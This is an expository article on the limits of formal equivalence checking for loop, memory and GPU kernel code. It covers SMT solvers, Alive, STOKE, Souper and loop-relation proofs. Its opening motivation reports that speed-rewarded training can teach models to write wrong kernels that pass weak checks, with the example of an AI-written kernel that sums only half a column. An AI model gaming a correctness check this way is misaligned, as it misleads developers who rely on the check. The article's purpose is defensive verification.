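# Limits of formal equivalence checking for loops, memory and parallel GPU code

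## What equivalence checking is and why a speed reward would use it

Equivalence checking means proving that two programs compute the same outputs on every valid input. One program, the reference, is already trusted, and the other, the candidate, is an optimized program meant to replace it. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than half a century, and chip makers use commercial equivalence checkers before they approve a hardware design. Checkers for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in machine learning, are much newer. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first one in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*. A kernel is a function that many GPU threads run at once, each on its own part of the data.

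Language models now write many such kernels, and developers train them for the job with reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, a test harness compiles and runs it, and a score determines which programs the model becomes more likely to write. A speed reward is a score that increases with the program's speedup, but only if some check has accepted the program as correct. The speedup is the running time of the reference program divided by that of the model's program. *MusaCoder* (2026), which covers training models to write kernels for Moore Threads GPUs, calls this arrangement "correctness-gated".

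A speed reward depends on correctness only through the check. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct program of the same speed, and leaving out part of the work is often an easy way to save time. Training can therefore teach a model to make any mistake that the check doesn't catch. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel, written by an AI system, that should add up a whole column of numbers but adds up only half of it. The next step of the computation is GELU, a function that maps strongly negative numbers to almost exactly zero. On the random inputs of the usual test, the half sum and the full sum are both strongly negative, so GELU hides the mistake. Across 400,000 sampled outputs, the two programs never differed by more than 0.0005, and the test allows a difference of 0.01. A speed reward that relied on this test would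 give the kernel full credit. A proof that the two programs are equal on every valid input would rule out such mistakes, which is why a speed reward would use an equivalence checker.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A candidate program is equivalent to a reference program if C(x) = R(x) for every x in V, where C(x) and R(x) are the outputs of the candidate and the reference on input x, and V is the set of valid inputs. Somebody has to choose V, which usually fixes the sizes of the tensors (the multi-dimensional arrays of numbers that kernels work on) and may also limit their values or require that two arrays do not overlap in memory. A candidate that fails only outside V still counts as equivalent. Somebody also has to decide when two outputs count as equal, because two correct kernels rarely agree to the last bit.

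Equivalence checking treats the reference as correct, so an equivalent candidate reproduces any errors in it. But good references are easy to find for machine learning kernels. Vu and Tan (2026) point out in *RACER* that a few dozen operations account for nearly all the computation of a large language model, and that each has a precise mathematical meaning and usually a trusted implementation in PyTorch.

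The RACER checker returns one of three verdicts. "Equivalent" means that it has found a proof. "Inequivalent" comes with a counterexample, a concrete input on which the two programs differ, and anyone can confirm it by running both programs on that input. "Unknown" covers everything else, including a proof search that ran out of time, and is not evidence for or against equivalence.

A checker is sound if every "equivalent" verdict is true under the checker's stated model of how programs run. It is complete if it can decide whether any two programs in the class it supports are equivalent. A tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. When a speed reward depends on the checker, an unsound verdict rewards a wrong program, and training then produces more programs like it. An incomplete checker leaves some correct, faster programs unrewarded.

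Commercial equivalence checkers have had both completeness and soundness bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Equifuzz, a program that generates elaborate hardware designs that are equivalent by construction to trivial ones. When a commercial checker failed to prove such a pair equal, it had a completeness bug. The false counterexample often contained the wrong value that the checker had computed for the design. When Donaldson's team then asked the checker to prove that the design outputs this value, it often did, so the fault was also a soundness bug. The bugs have since been confirmed and fixed, but they show that a soundness theorem about a method doesn't automatically cover the software that implements it.

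Some papers swap the words "sound" and "complete". Xin (2009), in *on definition of soundness and completeness*, complained that papers on program analysis kept defining the terms in unexpected ways. The usage varies because "sound" describes whatever a tool sets out to report. *A Theoretical Framework for Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (2020) presents a method for finding bugs in processors and uses "sound" to mean that every reported error is a real bug, which guarantees nothing about the designs that pass. Biberstein and his co-authors call their tool Dirigo complete because it reports only real bugs, although it leaves many kernels unsettled. The paper by Driscoll and colleagues uses "sound" in both senses. Its soundness theorem for equivalence checking guarantees that programs the checker accepts as equal are equal, while its theorem on "sound deadlock detection" guarantees that a reported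 deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever, can really happen. It is therefore safer to check which verdict a guarantee covers than to rely on the label.

### Why no checker can settle every pair

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program P, started on a given input I, ever stops. No algorithm does this correctly for all P and I. Suppose a candidate program ignores its own input, runs P on I, and then returns 0, while the reference program returns 0 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when P halts on I. An equivalence checker that settled every pair of programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Bruni uses the same device for a related proof in *Decidability*. Bun (2024), in *More on Reductions*, gives a formal proof for Turing machines by comparing an arbitrary machine with one that rejects every input.

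The theorem rules out a procedure that always finishes with the right answer on all pairs, but a checker may still settle most of the pairs that people care about, or all pairs of a restricted kind. For example, equivalence can always be decided for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string once from left to right. From two automata one can build a third that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree, and then test whether it accepts any string. Bun lists other ways to handle undecidability, including heuristics that work on most real instances and hints from programmers, such as loop invariants (statements that hold before a loop and after each of its iterations). Driscoll and colleagues restrict their checker to kernels whose thread counts, tensor sizes, memory addresses and branch decisions are fixed before the run, as they are in many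 machine learning kernels.

A practical checker has to reason about all inputs together because testing them one by one would take too long. A kernel on a real GPU has finite memory and finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. But two 32-bit inputs already allow about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second, and a single tensor may hold millions of 32-bit values.

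### What an SMT solver takes in and returns

Many checkers leave that reasoning to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as the widely used Z3 and cvc5. The solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula can involve integers, bit-vectors (fixed-width integers, as hardware stores them), arrays or real numbers. Most solvers read the language defined in *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), so a checker can pass the same formula to several of them. The solver returns "sat" together with values that make the formula true, "unsat" if no such values exist, or "unknown".

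The checker converts the programs into formulas that a solver can use. It does this by symbolic execution, which runs each program on variables instead of numbers so that each output becomes a formula over the inputs. The solver then searches for a valid input x with C(x) ≠ R(x). "Unsat" means that no such input exists, so the programs are equivalent. "Sat" means that they differ, and the solver returns values for x as a counterexample.

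For example, Vu and Tan found a bug in the hardshrink kernel of attorch, a library of kernels. With its usual threshold, hardshrink should keep a number x if |x| > 0.5 and otherwise return 0, but the attorch kernel kept x if |x| ≥ 0.5. Given the formula that the two results differ, a solver can return x = 0.5, where the reference yields 0 and the candidate yields 0.5. Once the programmer replaces ≥ with >, the formula has no solution, so the solver returns "unsat", which proves the two equal for every x.

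Solvers do not always reach a definite answer. The cvc5 documentation page *SMT Solver Outputs* lists quantifiers (phrases such as "for all i") as one possible cause of an "unknown" result. Donaldson reports that renaming variables or reordering statements can also make a proof that used to succeed fail or run out of time, even though these changes do not affect the query's meaning.

The usual alternative is differential testing, which runs both programs on sampled inputs and compares their outputs within a tolerance. It works on any program that runs, needs no model of the GPU, and exercises the real compiler and chip, so it is the standard check for new kernels. Reward designs such as that of *AMDKernelVault* (2026) rely on this kind of comparison. But differential testing checks only the sampled inputs. A random number is almost never exactly 0.5, so the test would normally miss the hardshrink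 bug. The tolerance must also allow for harmless rounding differences between correct kernels, and a real mistake can fall within it, as the half-summed column does. Biberstein and colleagues found 600 faulty kernels among 6,988 that had passed such a test.

### How a GPU runs a kernel

The kernel below computes softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Output t is the exponential of input t divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the inputs. The kernel is written in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's language for GPU programming, and adapted from an example by Driscoll and colleagues.

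```
__global__ void shares(const float *in, float *out, int n) {
    __shared__ float e[128];
    int t = threadIdx.x;        // the number of this thread
    e[t] = expf(in[t]);         // global memory to shared memory
    __syncthreads();            // barrier
    float total = 0.0f;
    for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
        total += e[k];
    out[t] = e[t] / total;      // result to global memory
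}
```

A program on the CPU launches the kernel and sets how many threads run it. Suppose n is 128 and the program launches the kernel with 128 threads. They all run the same code and differ only in their thread number t. Thread 5 reads the input at position 5 and eventually writes the output at position 5.

These 128 threads form one thread block, a group of threads that can share fast memory and wait for one another. Many papers call it a CTA ("cooperative thread array"). Real launches contain many blocks. The kernel with the half-summed column ran on 8,192 blocks of 256 threads each, or about 2.1 million threads.

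The arrays `in` and `out` are in global memory, which every thread of the launch can access and which keeps its contents after the kernel ends. The array `e` is in shared memory, a small, fast store that belongs to one block and lasts only until that block finishes. The variables `t`, `k` and `total` are private, so each thread has its own copy.

Each thread computes only one of the 128 exponentials but needs all of them, so the code calls `__syncthreads()`, a barrier that no thread in the block may pass until all of them have reached it. Without the barrier, thread 0 might read `e[100]` before thread 100 had written it. This would be a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and no synchronization orders the accesses. The result would depend on timing, so the kernel might pass a test a thousand times and fail later.

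Within a block, every 32 consecutive threads form a warp, so this block has four. Threads of one warp can exchange values without going through shared memory. On current NVIDIA GPUs they can also progress independently, as *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) explains. The older *Formal Analysis Techniques for Reliable GPU Programming* (Donaldson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues) describes them as running in lockstep, and many programmers used to leave out barriers between them on that assumption. Code that relies on lockstep, including the later examples in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial, may therefore contain races.

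This kind of barrier works only within a block, so threads in different blocks cannot wait for one another at a barrier in an ordinary launch. If one block needs another's finished results, programmers usually split the work into several launches, each of which reads what the previous one wrote to global memory.

Most of the recent checkers read PTX rather than CUDA code. PTX is the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents, and in it `__syncthreads()` becomes the instruction `bar.sync`. Compilers translate both CUDA C++ and Triton, a popular language for writing kernels in Python, into PTX, so one checker can compare a kernel in one language with a kernel in the other. NVIDIA's software then translates PTX into the machine code of a particular chip, and a proof about PTX does not cover this translation.

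The softmax kernel is short, but it has four features that loop-free, single-threaded integer code does not. Its loop runs n times, and n may vary. Its pointers `in` and `out` may refer to overlapping memory. Its threads may execute their steps in a vast number of orders. It adds and divides in floating point, which rounds the results.

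## Why loop-free integer code can be checked automatically

A program without loops executes each of its instructions at most once, so a formula not much longer than the program can describe everything it computes. If all values are integers of a fixed width, a solver can in principle always decide whether two such programs compute the same results. Compiler developers have used this method for years to check small optimizations.

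### Turning two programs into one formula

Suppose a program has to average two unsigned 8-bit integers and round down. The obvious method is to add them and halve the sum, but eight bits hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, and the addition drops any ninth bit. Kroening and Strichman (2016), in *Bit Vectors*, give the example of 200 + 100. The sum is 300, or 100101100 in binary, and its last eight bits are 00101100, or 44. Halving 44 gives 22, but the correct average is 150.

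Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022) lists several methods, including (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1). AND and XOR work on each pair of bits separately, and >> 1 shifts all bits one place to the right, which halves a number and drops the remainder. For 200 and 100, x AND y is 64 and x XOR y is 172, so the result is 64 + 86 = 150.

To compare the two methods, a checker gives the result of each instruction its own variable:

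```
Program A: add, then halve       Program B: AND and XOR
a1 = x + y                       b1 = x AND y
a2 = a1 >> 1                     b2 = x XOR y
                                 b3 = b2 >> 1
                                 b4 = b1 + b3
```

The checker treats these six assignments as equations over the shared inputs x and y, adds the condition a2 ≠ b4, and passes everything to an SMT solver. Each assignment needs a fresh variable because a program may assign to the same name twice. The assignment i = i + 1 is valid in a program, but no number satisfies it as an equation. A formula that contained it would have no solution, and the checker would wrongly report the programs as equivalent. An if-statement also becomes an equation, in which the result equals one value if the condition holds and another otherwise.

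Here the solver returns "sat" with an input such as x = 200 and y = 100. This shows that the programs differ, but not which one is wrong. Checking program B against the true average requires a reference that computes the sum in nine bits, where it always fits, and then halves it. With that reference the solver returns "unsat", because none of the 65,536 input pairs makes the outputs differ.

A short calculation confirms the result. Any two bits p and q satisfy p + q = 2(p AND q) + (p XOR q), which can be checked by trying 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1. Multiplying the equation for each pair of bits by their place value and adding the results gives x + y = 2(x AND y) + (x XOR y). Program B computes half of the right-hand side, rounded down. Its last addition cannot overflow, because the average of two numbers up to 255 is at most 255. Program A fails on all 32,640 pairs whose sum is 256 or more,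 and its answer for each is 128 too small.

### Reducing bit-vectors to true and false

A solver can reach the same verdict without any such insight. The most common method is bit-blasting, which Kroening and Strichman call flattening. It replaces each 8-bit variable with eight variables that are either true (1) or false (0), and each instruction with logical equations between them. For example, bit i of b1 is x[i] AND y[i]. Bit i of b3 is bit i+1 of b2, and the top bit of b3 is 0. Addition works as it does on paper, with a carry k[i] into each position:

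```
sum bit:     s[i]   = x[i] XOR y[i] XOR k[i]
next carry:  k[i+1] = (x[i] AND y[i]) OR ((x[i] XOR y[i]) AND k[i])
start:       k[0]   = 0
```

In 200 + 100, both numbers have a 1 in the position worth 64, which produces a carry into the position worth 128. 200 also has a 1 in that position, so another carry, k[8], leaves the top. No equation of program A uses k[8], so the formula loses the ninth bit just as the program does. The condition a2 ≠ b4 now means at least one of the eight pairs of output bits differs.

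The checker has reduced the question to propositional logic, so a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, can answer it. There are finitely many ways to assign the variables, so the solver always reaches "sat" or "unsat" given enough time and memory. The halting problem is not an obstacle because a loop-free program always stops. Modern SAT solvers also avoid trying the assignments one by one. When some choices lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which ones caused it and rules out every other assignment that contains those choices.

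### What counts as correct when the reference has undefined behavior

Checking compiler optimizations requires a weaker condition than equality, because languages such as C leave some operations undefined. C does not define what a program does if it divides by zero or a signed addition overflows, so a compiler may assume that neither happens. For example, it may replace the signed comparison x + 1 > x with "true". On a processor whose arithmetic wraps, the two differ when x has its largest value, since in eight bits 127 + 1 gives −128. A checker that required equality would reject this legitimate optimization.

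*Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, 2015) uses refinement to handle undefined behavior. Its checker, Alive, is for developers of LLVM, the compiler framework behind the C compiler Clang and many others. Alive checks peephole optimizations, which replace a few instructions with more efficient ones. A candidate refines a reference if, on every input for which the reference is defined, the candidate is also defined and gives the same result. On all other inputs, the candidate may do anything. Refinement can hold in only one direction. For example, "true" refines x + 1 > x, but x + 1 > x does not refine "true", because it would add an undefined case.

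In LLVM some operations, such as division by zero, are undefined at once. Others return a "poison" value, which causes undefined behavior only if the program later depends on it, for instance to choose a branch. An addition that overflows although the compiler has marked it as free of overflow is one example. For each instruction, Alive therefore has the solver search for three kinds of input:

- The reference is defined, but the candidate is not.
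- The reference is free of poison, but the candidate returns poison.
- The reference is defined and free of poison, but the results differ.

The optimization is correct if all three searches return "unsat". LLVM also has "undef" values, which stand for the unknown contents of uninitialized memory. When these are present, every value the candidate may return must be one the reference could have returned. The formula then needs both "for all" and "there exists", which makes it harder to solve. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, note that LLVM has since deprecated undef.

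Lopes and colleagues translated 334 LLVM optimizations into Alive's language and found eight wrong, although random testing had already covered this code. Four introduced undefined behavior. Another replaced (x · 2^a) / b with x / (b / 2^a) whenever 2^a divides b. Alive's counterexample uses signed 4-bit integers, which range from −8 to 7, with x = −1, a = 3 and b = −8. The original expression evaluates to −8 / −8 = 1. In the replacement, 2^3 = 8 does not fit and wraps to −8, so b / 2^a becomes 1 instead of −1, and the replacement evaluates to −1.

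The team also checked new code before it entered LLVM. In August 2014 a developer proposed an optimization that made one standard benchmark 3.8% faster. Alive found bugs in the first two versions and proved the third correct. The third version kept the full speedup. A model rewarded for speed would propose such optimizations in the developer's place. LLVM developers now rely on Alive's successor, Alive2 (*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, 2026). Alive2 also accepts functions with loops, but checks only a fixed number of iterations.

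All these proofs hold for particular integer widths. Kroening and Strichman point out that bit-vector arithmetic becomes undecidable once widths may be arbitrary, and a result for one width need not hold for another. For example, three values can all be different if they have two bits each, but not if they have only one. Alive therefore checks an optimization separately for every combination of widths up to 64 bits. Lopes and Regehr give an example in *Alive2* with 2,016 combinations.

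### Superoptimizers and the size of their fragments

A superoptimizer searches for the most efficient instructions that do the same job as a given piece of code, instead of applying a fixed list of optimizations. Most of the candidates it generates are wrong, so it needs an automatic correctness check, much as a reward for speed does.

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) presents STOKE, which makes random changes to machine code for 64-bit x86 processors and scores each version for correctness and estimated speed. Its candidates have at most 50 instructions and no loops. The checker represents registers as bit-vectors of 8 to 128 bits. For every pair of memory accesses, it adds the condition that if the addresses are equal, the values are too. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accesses, so this works best for code that rarely accesses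 memory. Unoptimized code constantly uses the stack, the memory for local variables, so STOKE assumes that every stack address is a fixed distance from the stack pointer and treats each stack location as an ordinary variable.

The checker could handle fewer than 100 candidates per second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 test cases per second. STOKE therefore runs each candidate on test inputs first, 32 by default, and calls the checker only if the candidate passes them all. When the checker finds a counterexample, STOKE can add it to the tests. After a few additions, the tests predicted the checker's results well. A speed reward could work the same way. Tests would filter out most of the incorrect programs, and the checker would determine whether the remaining programs are correct.

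In its best-known result, STOKE turned 116 lines of unoptimized assembly code for a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL into 11 instructions. They ran 1.6 times as fast as the fully optimized output of the compiler GCC. But when a program has a loop, STOKE can improve only the loop-free pieces. In a program that doubles every number in a linked list, STOKE sped up the loop body, but its code still copied a pointer to and from memory in each iteration. GCC removed those copies and produced faster code.

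Souper (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) has an even narrower range, supporting 51 integer instructions and modeling neither memory nor loops. It starts from an integer result and collects the instructions that the result depends on, stopping at a load from memory, a floating-point operation or anything else it cannot model. Sasnauskas and colleagues wrote that solvers could already verify optimizations involving "tens to hundreds of instructions". They tried Souper on Wikipedia's implementations of the Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits in an integer. Souper can prove the first three equivalent. The fourth contains a loop, which Souper would have to unroll completely, and the fifth reads a table from memory.

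Short fragments also keep the total computation down, because a superoptimizer sends so many queries. According to *PrediPrune* (2025), Souper may generate from a few to several hundred candidates for one fragment, and it passes each to the solver. When applied to the core of the Windows operating system, with fragments limited to five instructions and the search to one minute each, Souper found more efficient versions of 935 out of 15,846 fragments. Compiling LLVM and Clang took 88 minutes with Souper and 13 without it, although a repeat run that reused stored results took 14.

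Souper's results also show a weakness of refinement. Several standard benchmark programs misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the team stopped it from exploiting undefined behavior. Some of these programs execute undefined operations, and refinement does not restrict what happens then. A refinement proof therefore protects users only if the reference stays defined on their inputs.

### Where solvers run out of time

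The solver is guaranteed to answer eventually, but it can take too long to be useful, usually because of multiplication and division. Bit-blasting turns a multiplication into a chain of additions, one for each bit of the second factor. Kroening and Strichman count 313 true-or-false variables and 1,001 clauses (the simple conditions that a SAT solver works on) for an 8-bit multiplication, and 20,417 variables and 68,929 clauses for a 64-bit one. Division also involves a multiplication, because to divide a by b, the formula introduces an unknown quotient q and remainder r and requires that q · b + r = a and r < b.

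SAT solvers routinely handle larger formulas than these, but the bits of a product are so interconnected that it is hard to choose which variable the solver should try next. Bit-blasting also discards algebraic rules such as a · b = b · a. The two products become different circuits, and the solver has to prove from individual bits that their outputs are equal.

STOKE's solver failed to finish when a query contained two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, and some test programs had four. Schkufza and colleagues therefore replaced each of these operations with an uninterpreted function, about which the solver can assume only that equal inputs give equal results. An "equivalent" verdict is still reliable because it holds for every such function, including real multiplication. But the checker can no longer prove, for example, that multiplying a 64-bit number by two is the same as shifting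 it left by one place.

Alive usually took a few seconds to check an optimization, even though this could involve thousands of solver calls. Some optimizations with multiplication or division took several hours or longer at larger bit widths, so the team checked those only at smaller widths. Souper had trouble with long formulas in general. Its running time appeared to grow exponentially on very large fragments, and by default it now skips the small minority whose description exceeds one kilobyte.

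Newer solvers have raised the limit but not removed it. *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* (2025) explains that Z3 and Bitwuzla, two leading solvers, combine bit-blasting with methods that reason about whole integers. In an earlier solver, Boolector, one such combination was up to 1,000 times as fast as bit-blasting alone.

Liao and colleagues tested Alive2 on 30 correct loop-free optimizations and 30 wrong ones. Within its usual limit of ten seconds, Alive2 proved half of the correct ones, each in less than a second. Given two hours for each of the other 15, it proved only five, with a median time of 941 seconds. For example, it could not prove in two hours that (x / y) · y ≤ x for unsigned 32-bit integers, which is true because division rounds down. Wrong optimizations were much easier because one counterexample is enough to refute them. Alive2 refuted 29 of the 30, with a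 median time of about 0.1 seconds. Ten of the eleven timeouts were therefore on correct code, so a speed reward that treated a timeout as a failure would have penalized mostly correct programs.

A solver can also return a wrong answer. Sasnauskas and colleagues traced one misbehaving program to an incorrect result from Z3, whose developers quickly fixed the bug. Liao and colleagues avoid both problems with Trivet, in which a language model writes a proof and the proof assistant Lean checks it. Because such a proof can use algebra, Trivet proved the statement about (x / y) · y in 339 seconds, and it proved all 30 correct optimizations. On easy cases, it takes a median of 463 seconds, while Alive2 takes less than one. Trivet does not yet support memory operations or floating point.

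## Loops: unrolling, invariants and matching two loops

The method for loop-free code gives each instruction's result its own variable. In a loop, the same instruction produces a new result in every iteration, so if the number of iterations depends on the input, the checker can't determine how many variables it needs. It can either check only the first few iterations, or find a relation between the two programs' loops and prove by induction that the relation holds after any number of iterations.

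### Why a loop has no fixed formula

The reference below sums the n elements of an array. The candidate adds four elements per iteration, then any remaining elements one at a time. All values are unsigned 32-bit integers.

```
Reference                  Candidate
t = 0                      s0 = s1 = s2 = s3 = 0
k = 0                      i = 0
while (k < n) {            while (n - i >= 4) {
    t = t + a[k]               s0 = s0 + a[i]
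    k = k + 1                  s1 = s1 + a[i+1]
}                              s2 = s2 + a[i+2]
return t                       s3 = s3 + a[i+3]
                               i = i + 4
                           }
                           u = s0 + s1 + s2 + s3
                           while (i < n) {
                               u = u + a[i]
                               i = i + 1
                           }
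                           return u
```

Compilers often rewrite loops in this way because a processor can do the four additions with one instruction. This is called vectorization, and the variables s0 to s3 are the four lanes.

Describing the reference's result takes one equation per loop iteration. If n is 2, the equations are t1 = 0 + a[0] and t2 = t1 + a[1]. A 32-bit n can be as large as 4,294,967,295, so a formula covering every possible n would need more than four billion copies of the loop body. A shorter formula is t[k+1] = t[k] + a[k] for all k below n, but it uses a quantifier, and a proof about every k needs induction, which SMT solvers do not usually carry out on their own.

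### Bounded unrolling and its blind spot

Alive2, the LLVM checker, copies each loop body a fixed number of times and adds the condition that no execution needs another iteration. The resulting code has no loops, so the solver can handle it as before. However, the verdict covers only executions that finish within the bound, so Alive2 misses every error that takes more iterations to appear, as Lopes and Regehr explain.

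Suppose the candidate's wide loop lacks the line that adds a[i+3], so it skips every fourth element. A check limited to arrays of length 3 or less reports no error, because n − i is always below 4, so the candidate never enters the wide loop, and its second loop is correct. At length 4, the array 0, 0, 0, 1 exposes the mistake, because the reference returns 1 and the candidate returns 0.

Raising the bound to 4 would catch this mistake but not others:

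| Mistake in the candidate | Shortest array that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The line for s3 is missing | 4 elements |
| The first line of the wide loop is s0 = a[i], which discards the earlier value of s0 | 8 elements |
| The wide loop's condition is i + 4 <= n | 4,294,967,292 elements |

The last condition is not equivalent to n − i >= 4, because i + 4 can overflow. When i reaches 4,294,967,292, the sum wraps around to 0, which is never greater than n, so the loop runs forever. Unrolling the loop to any practical bound would miss this.

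Lopes and Regehr recommend at least two copies of the loop body, even for optimizations that don't change loops. If vectorization packs 32 iterations into one, they recommend 64 copies, so that the check covers two iterations of the wide loop. On LLVM's own tests, Alive2 proved fewer optimizations correct as the number of copies increased, because more checks ran out of time or memory. In a separate test, Alive2 found 29 of 36 randomly chosen known LLVM bugs. One of the seven it missed was in a loop that takes about 65,000 iterations to exit.

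Lopes and Regehr accept missed bugs because they want Alive2 to raise no false alarms, which suits compiler developers. When code is rewarded for speed, missed bugs are worse than false alarms, and code running on short arrays never enters the wide loops that make it fast. Unrolling is safe only if the bound covers every valid input, which is possible when tensor sizes are fixed in advance.

### Proving a relation between the two loops

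Induction removes the bound. It is easier to relate the two programs directly than to specify what each one computes, because solvers have no built-in operation for a sum of variable length. The second approach would require proving the loop invariant that t is always the sum of the first k elements, proving a similar invariant for the candidate, and comparing the two.

For the correct candidate, the relation is that after j iterations of the wide loop and 4j iterations of the reference:

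- i = k = 4j, and i ≤ n
- s0 + s1 + s2 + s3 = t

The proof has three parts:

1. **Start.** Before either loop runs, j, i and k are 0, and so are t and all four lanes, so the relation holds.
2. **Step.** Suppose that the relation holds and the candidate begins another wide iteration. Then n − i is at least 4. Since k = i, the reference also has at least four elements left, so it runs four more iterations. It adds a[k], a[k+1], a[k+2] and a[k+3] to t, while the candidate adds the same four numbers to its lanes. The lanes therefore still add up to t. Both counters have risen by 4, and i is still at most n.
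3. **Exit.** When the candidate leaves the wide loop, u becomes s0 + s1 + s2 + s3, which equals t. At most three elements remain, and both programs now add them one at a time. A second relation, u = t and i = k, holds at this point and after each further iteration. Both programs stop when their counter reaches n, so they return the same number.

Each part is a loop-free question for the solver. The step for the wide loop contains one copy of the candidate's loop body and four copies of the reference's. It covers arrays of every length because it treats i, t and the lanes as unknowns. The step exposes all three mistakes in the table. Without the line for s3, the lanes no longer add up to t. With s0 = a[i], the same happens whenever s0 was not already 0. With the condition i + 4 <= n, the candidate can begin another iteration when the reference has fewer than four elements left.

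The step can fail even when the programs are equivalent. If the relation did not include i ≤ n, the solver could start the step at i = k = n + 1. Then n − i would wrap around to 4,294,967,295, so the candidate would continue while the reference stopped. The proof would fail even though no real execution reaches this state. The checker must then try a stronger relation or return "unknown".

The step works because integers can be added in any order. Floating-point addition rounds, so reordering it can change the result.

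### Why the relation is hard to find

Checking a relation is routine, but a person or tool must first propose it by choosing which iterations to match and which equations hold at the matched points. These choices depend on each other. If a checker matched each wide iteration with one reference iteration, then after j iterations the candidate would have added 4j elements and the reference only j. The relation would have to describe the sum of the 3j elements that only the candidate had added, which is as hard as describing the whole loop. If the checker matched each wide iteration with four reference iterations, a simple equation would be enough.

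The number of possible matchings grows very quickly. Gupta, Rose and Bansal (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Correlation Algorithm for Translation Validation*, give the example of a short C function that uses two nested loops to add up part of a table. If one step may cover up to eight iterations, there are about 10^14 ways to match the function with its compiled version. At one second each, trying them all would take about three million years.

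Early tools avoided most of this search by assuming that the two programs had similar loops. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a checker that compares a program before and after each pass of the C compiler GCC. This approach, called translation validation, checks each output of a compiler instead of proving the compiler correct. Necula's checker matches the branches of the two versions by simple rules, then works backwards from the condition that they return the same result to find the equations that must hold earlier.

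In Necula's main example, a loop stores g · i + 3 at position i of an array. The compiler replaces the multiplication with a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g in each iteration. The relation r = g · i + 3 links the two loops, and it still holds after each iteration because g · (i + 1) + 3 = r + g.

Necula ran the checker while compiling GCC itself, which had 5,909 functions, and the Linux kernel. For GCC's loop optimizations, the checker failed to match branches in 3.0% of cases and left 3.2% of the equations unproved. For instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions but leaves loops intact, the figures were 0% and 0.01%. The checker could not handle loop unrolling, because it required every branch in the new version to be a copy of one in the old version.

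Another way to organize such a proof is to merge the two programs into one product program, as Barthe, Crespo and Kunz do in *Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (2011), so that an ordinary tool for single programs can do the proof. For the array sum, the product program's main loop would run one iteration of the candidate and four of the reference, then assert that the lanes add up to t. One must still choose a matching. Unrolling the reference four times first makes the loops correspond one to one, but this requires knowing what the optimizer did. In *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (2019), Churchill, Padon and colleagues call the method brittle when an optimization is unforeseen.

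### Learning the relation from test runs

A checker can guess the equations from test runs. Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues (2013), in *Data-driven equivalence checking*, run both programs on the same inputs and record their variables at matched points. They then use linear algebra to find every linear equation that holds in all the records. For the array sum, these would include i = k and s0 + s1 + s2 + s3 = t. An equation may hold only by chance, but the checker remains sound because the solver still has to prove it, so a wrong guess only wastes time. The tool matches loop iterations one to one, so it fails on unrolled loops.

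Churchill and colleagues use test runs to find the matching as well. Their tool first picks a simple equation between a variable of one program and a variable of the other, such as i = k. It then searches the recorded runs for pairs of moments when the equation holds. In the array sum, the candidate has i = 4 after one wide iteration, and the reference has k = 4 after four iterations, so the tool matches these two moments. The instructions between one matched pair and the next become one step of the proof.

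The tool learns further equations and inequalities from the runs and drops those it cannot prove, a method called Houdini. The solver then checks that the steps cover every possible pair of executions. The tool rejects any matching in which one program could loop forever while the other takes no steps. If a proof fails, the tool tries another equation. It tried 182 to 3,318 equations per pair of programs, and on average 3.1% of them gave a matching that also fitted a separate set of test runs.

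This method does not need a fixed ratio between the two loops' iteration counts. In the team's main example, the candidate first handles one array element separately if the length is odd, then flips the bits of two elements at a time. When its loop runs m times, the reference's loop runs 2m or 2m + 1 times. Earlier automatic tools failed on this example.

Churchill and colleagues tested the tool on 28 functions from a standard vectorization benchmark, compiling each with GCC and Clang at a high optimization level. The tool proved 55 of the 56 compiled versions equivalent to lightly optimized code and timed out on the other. The selection was favorable because the team had excluded functions with two-dimensional arrays, function calls or reordered loops. They also replaced floating-point numbers with integers and assumed that different arrays do not overlap.

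The tool also verified a handwritten version of `strlen` from the GNU C library, which finds the length of a text by searching for its final zero byte. The handwritten code checks one byte at a time until it reaches an address divisible by 8, then reads eight bytes at a time, so the number of single-byte steps depends on where the text starts in memory. The proof took 3.3 minutes on one processor core. It does not model page faults, the errors that occur when a program reads memory it may not access. The code can read past the end of the text, but this is harmless on x86 processors because the extra bytes always lie on the same memory page as the end of the text.

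The vectorized functions took much longer, with a median of 45 CPU hours and a maximum of 1,166. A typical proof cost about $0.45 on rented machines at the time. That is cheap for one library function, but such proofs are too slow for a training run that scores many thousands of programs.

### Building the matching step by step

Tools that learn from test runs do poorly when the loop body contains branches, because the runs must cover every path. Gupta and colleagues describe a loop that treats negative, zero and positive elements differently. If the compiled version handles four elements at a time without branches, one of its iterations corresponds to 3^4 = 81 different paths through the reference. With eight elements, there are 6,561 paths.

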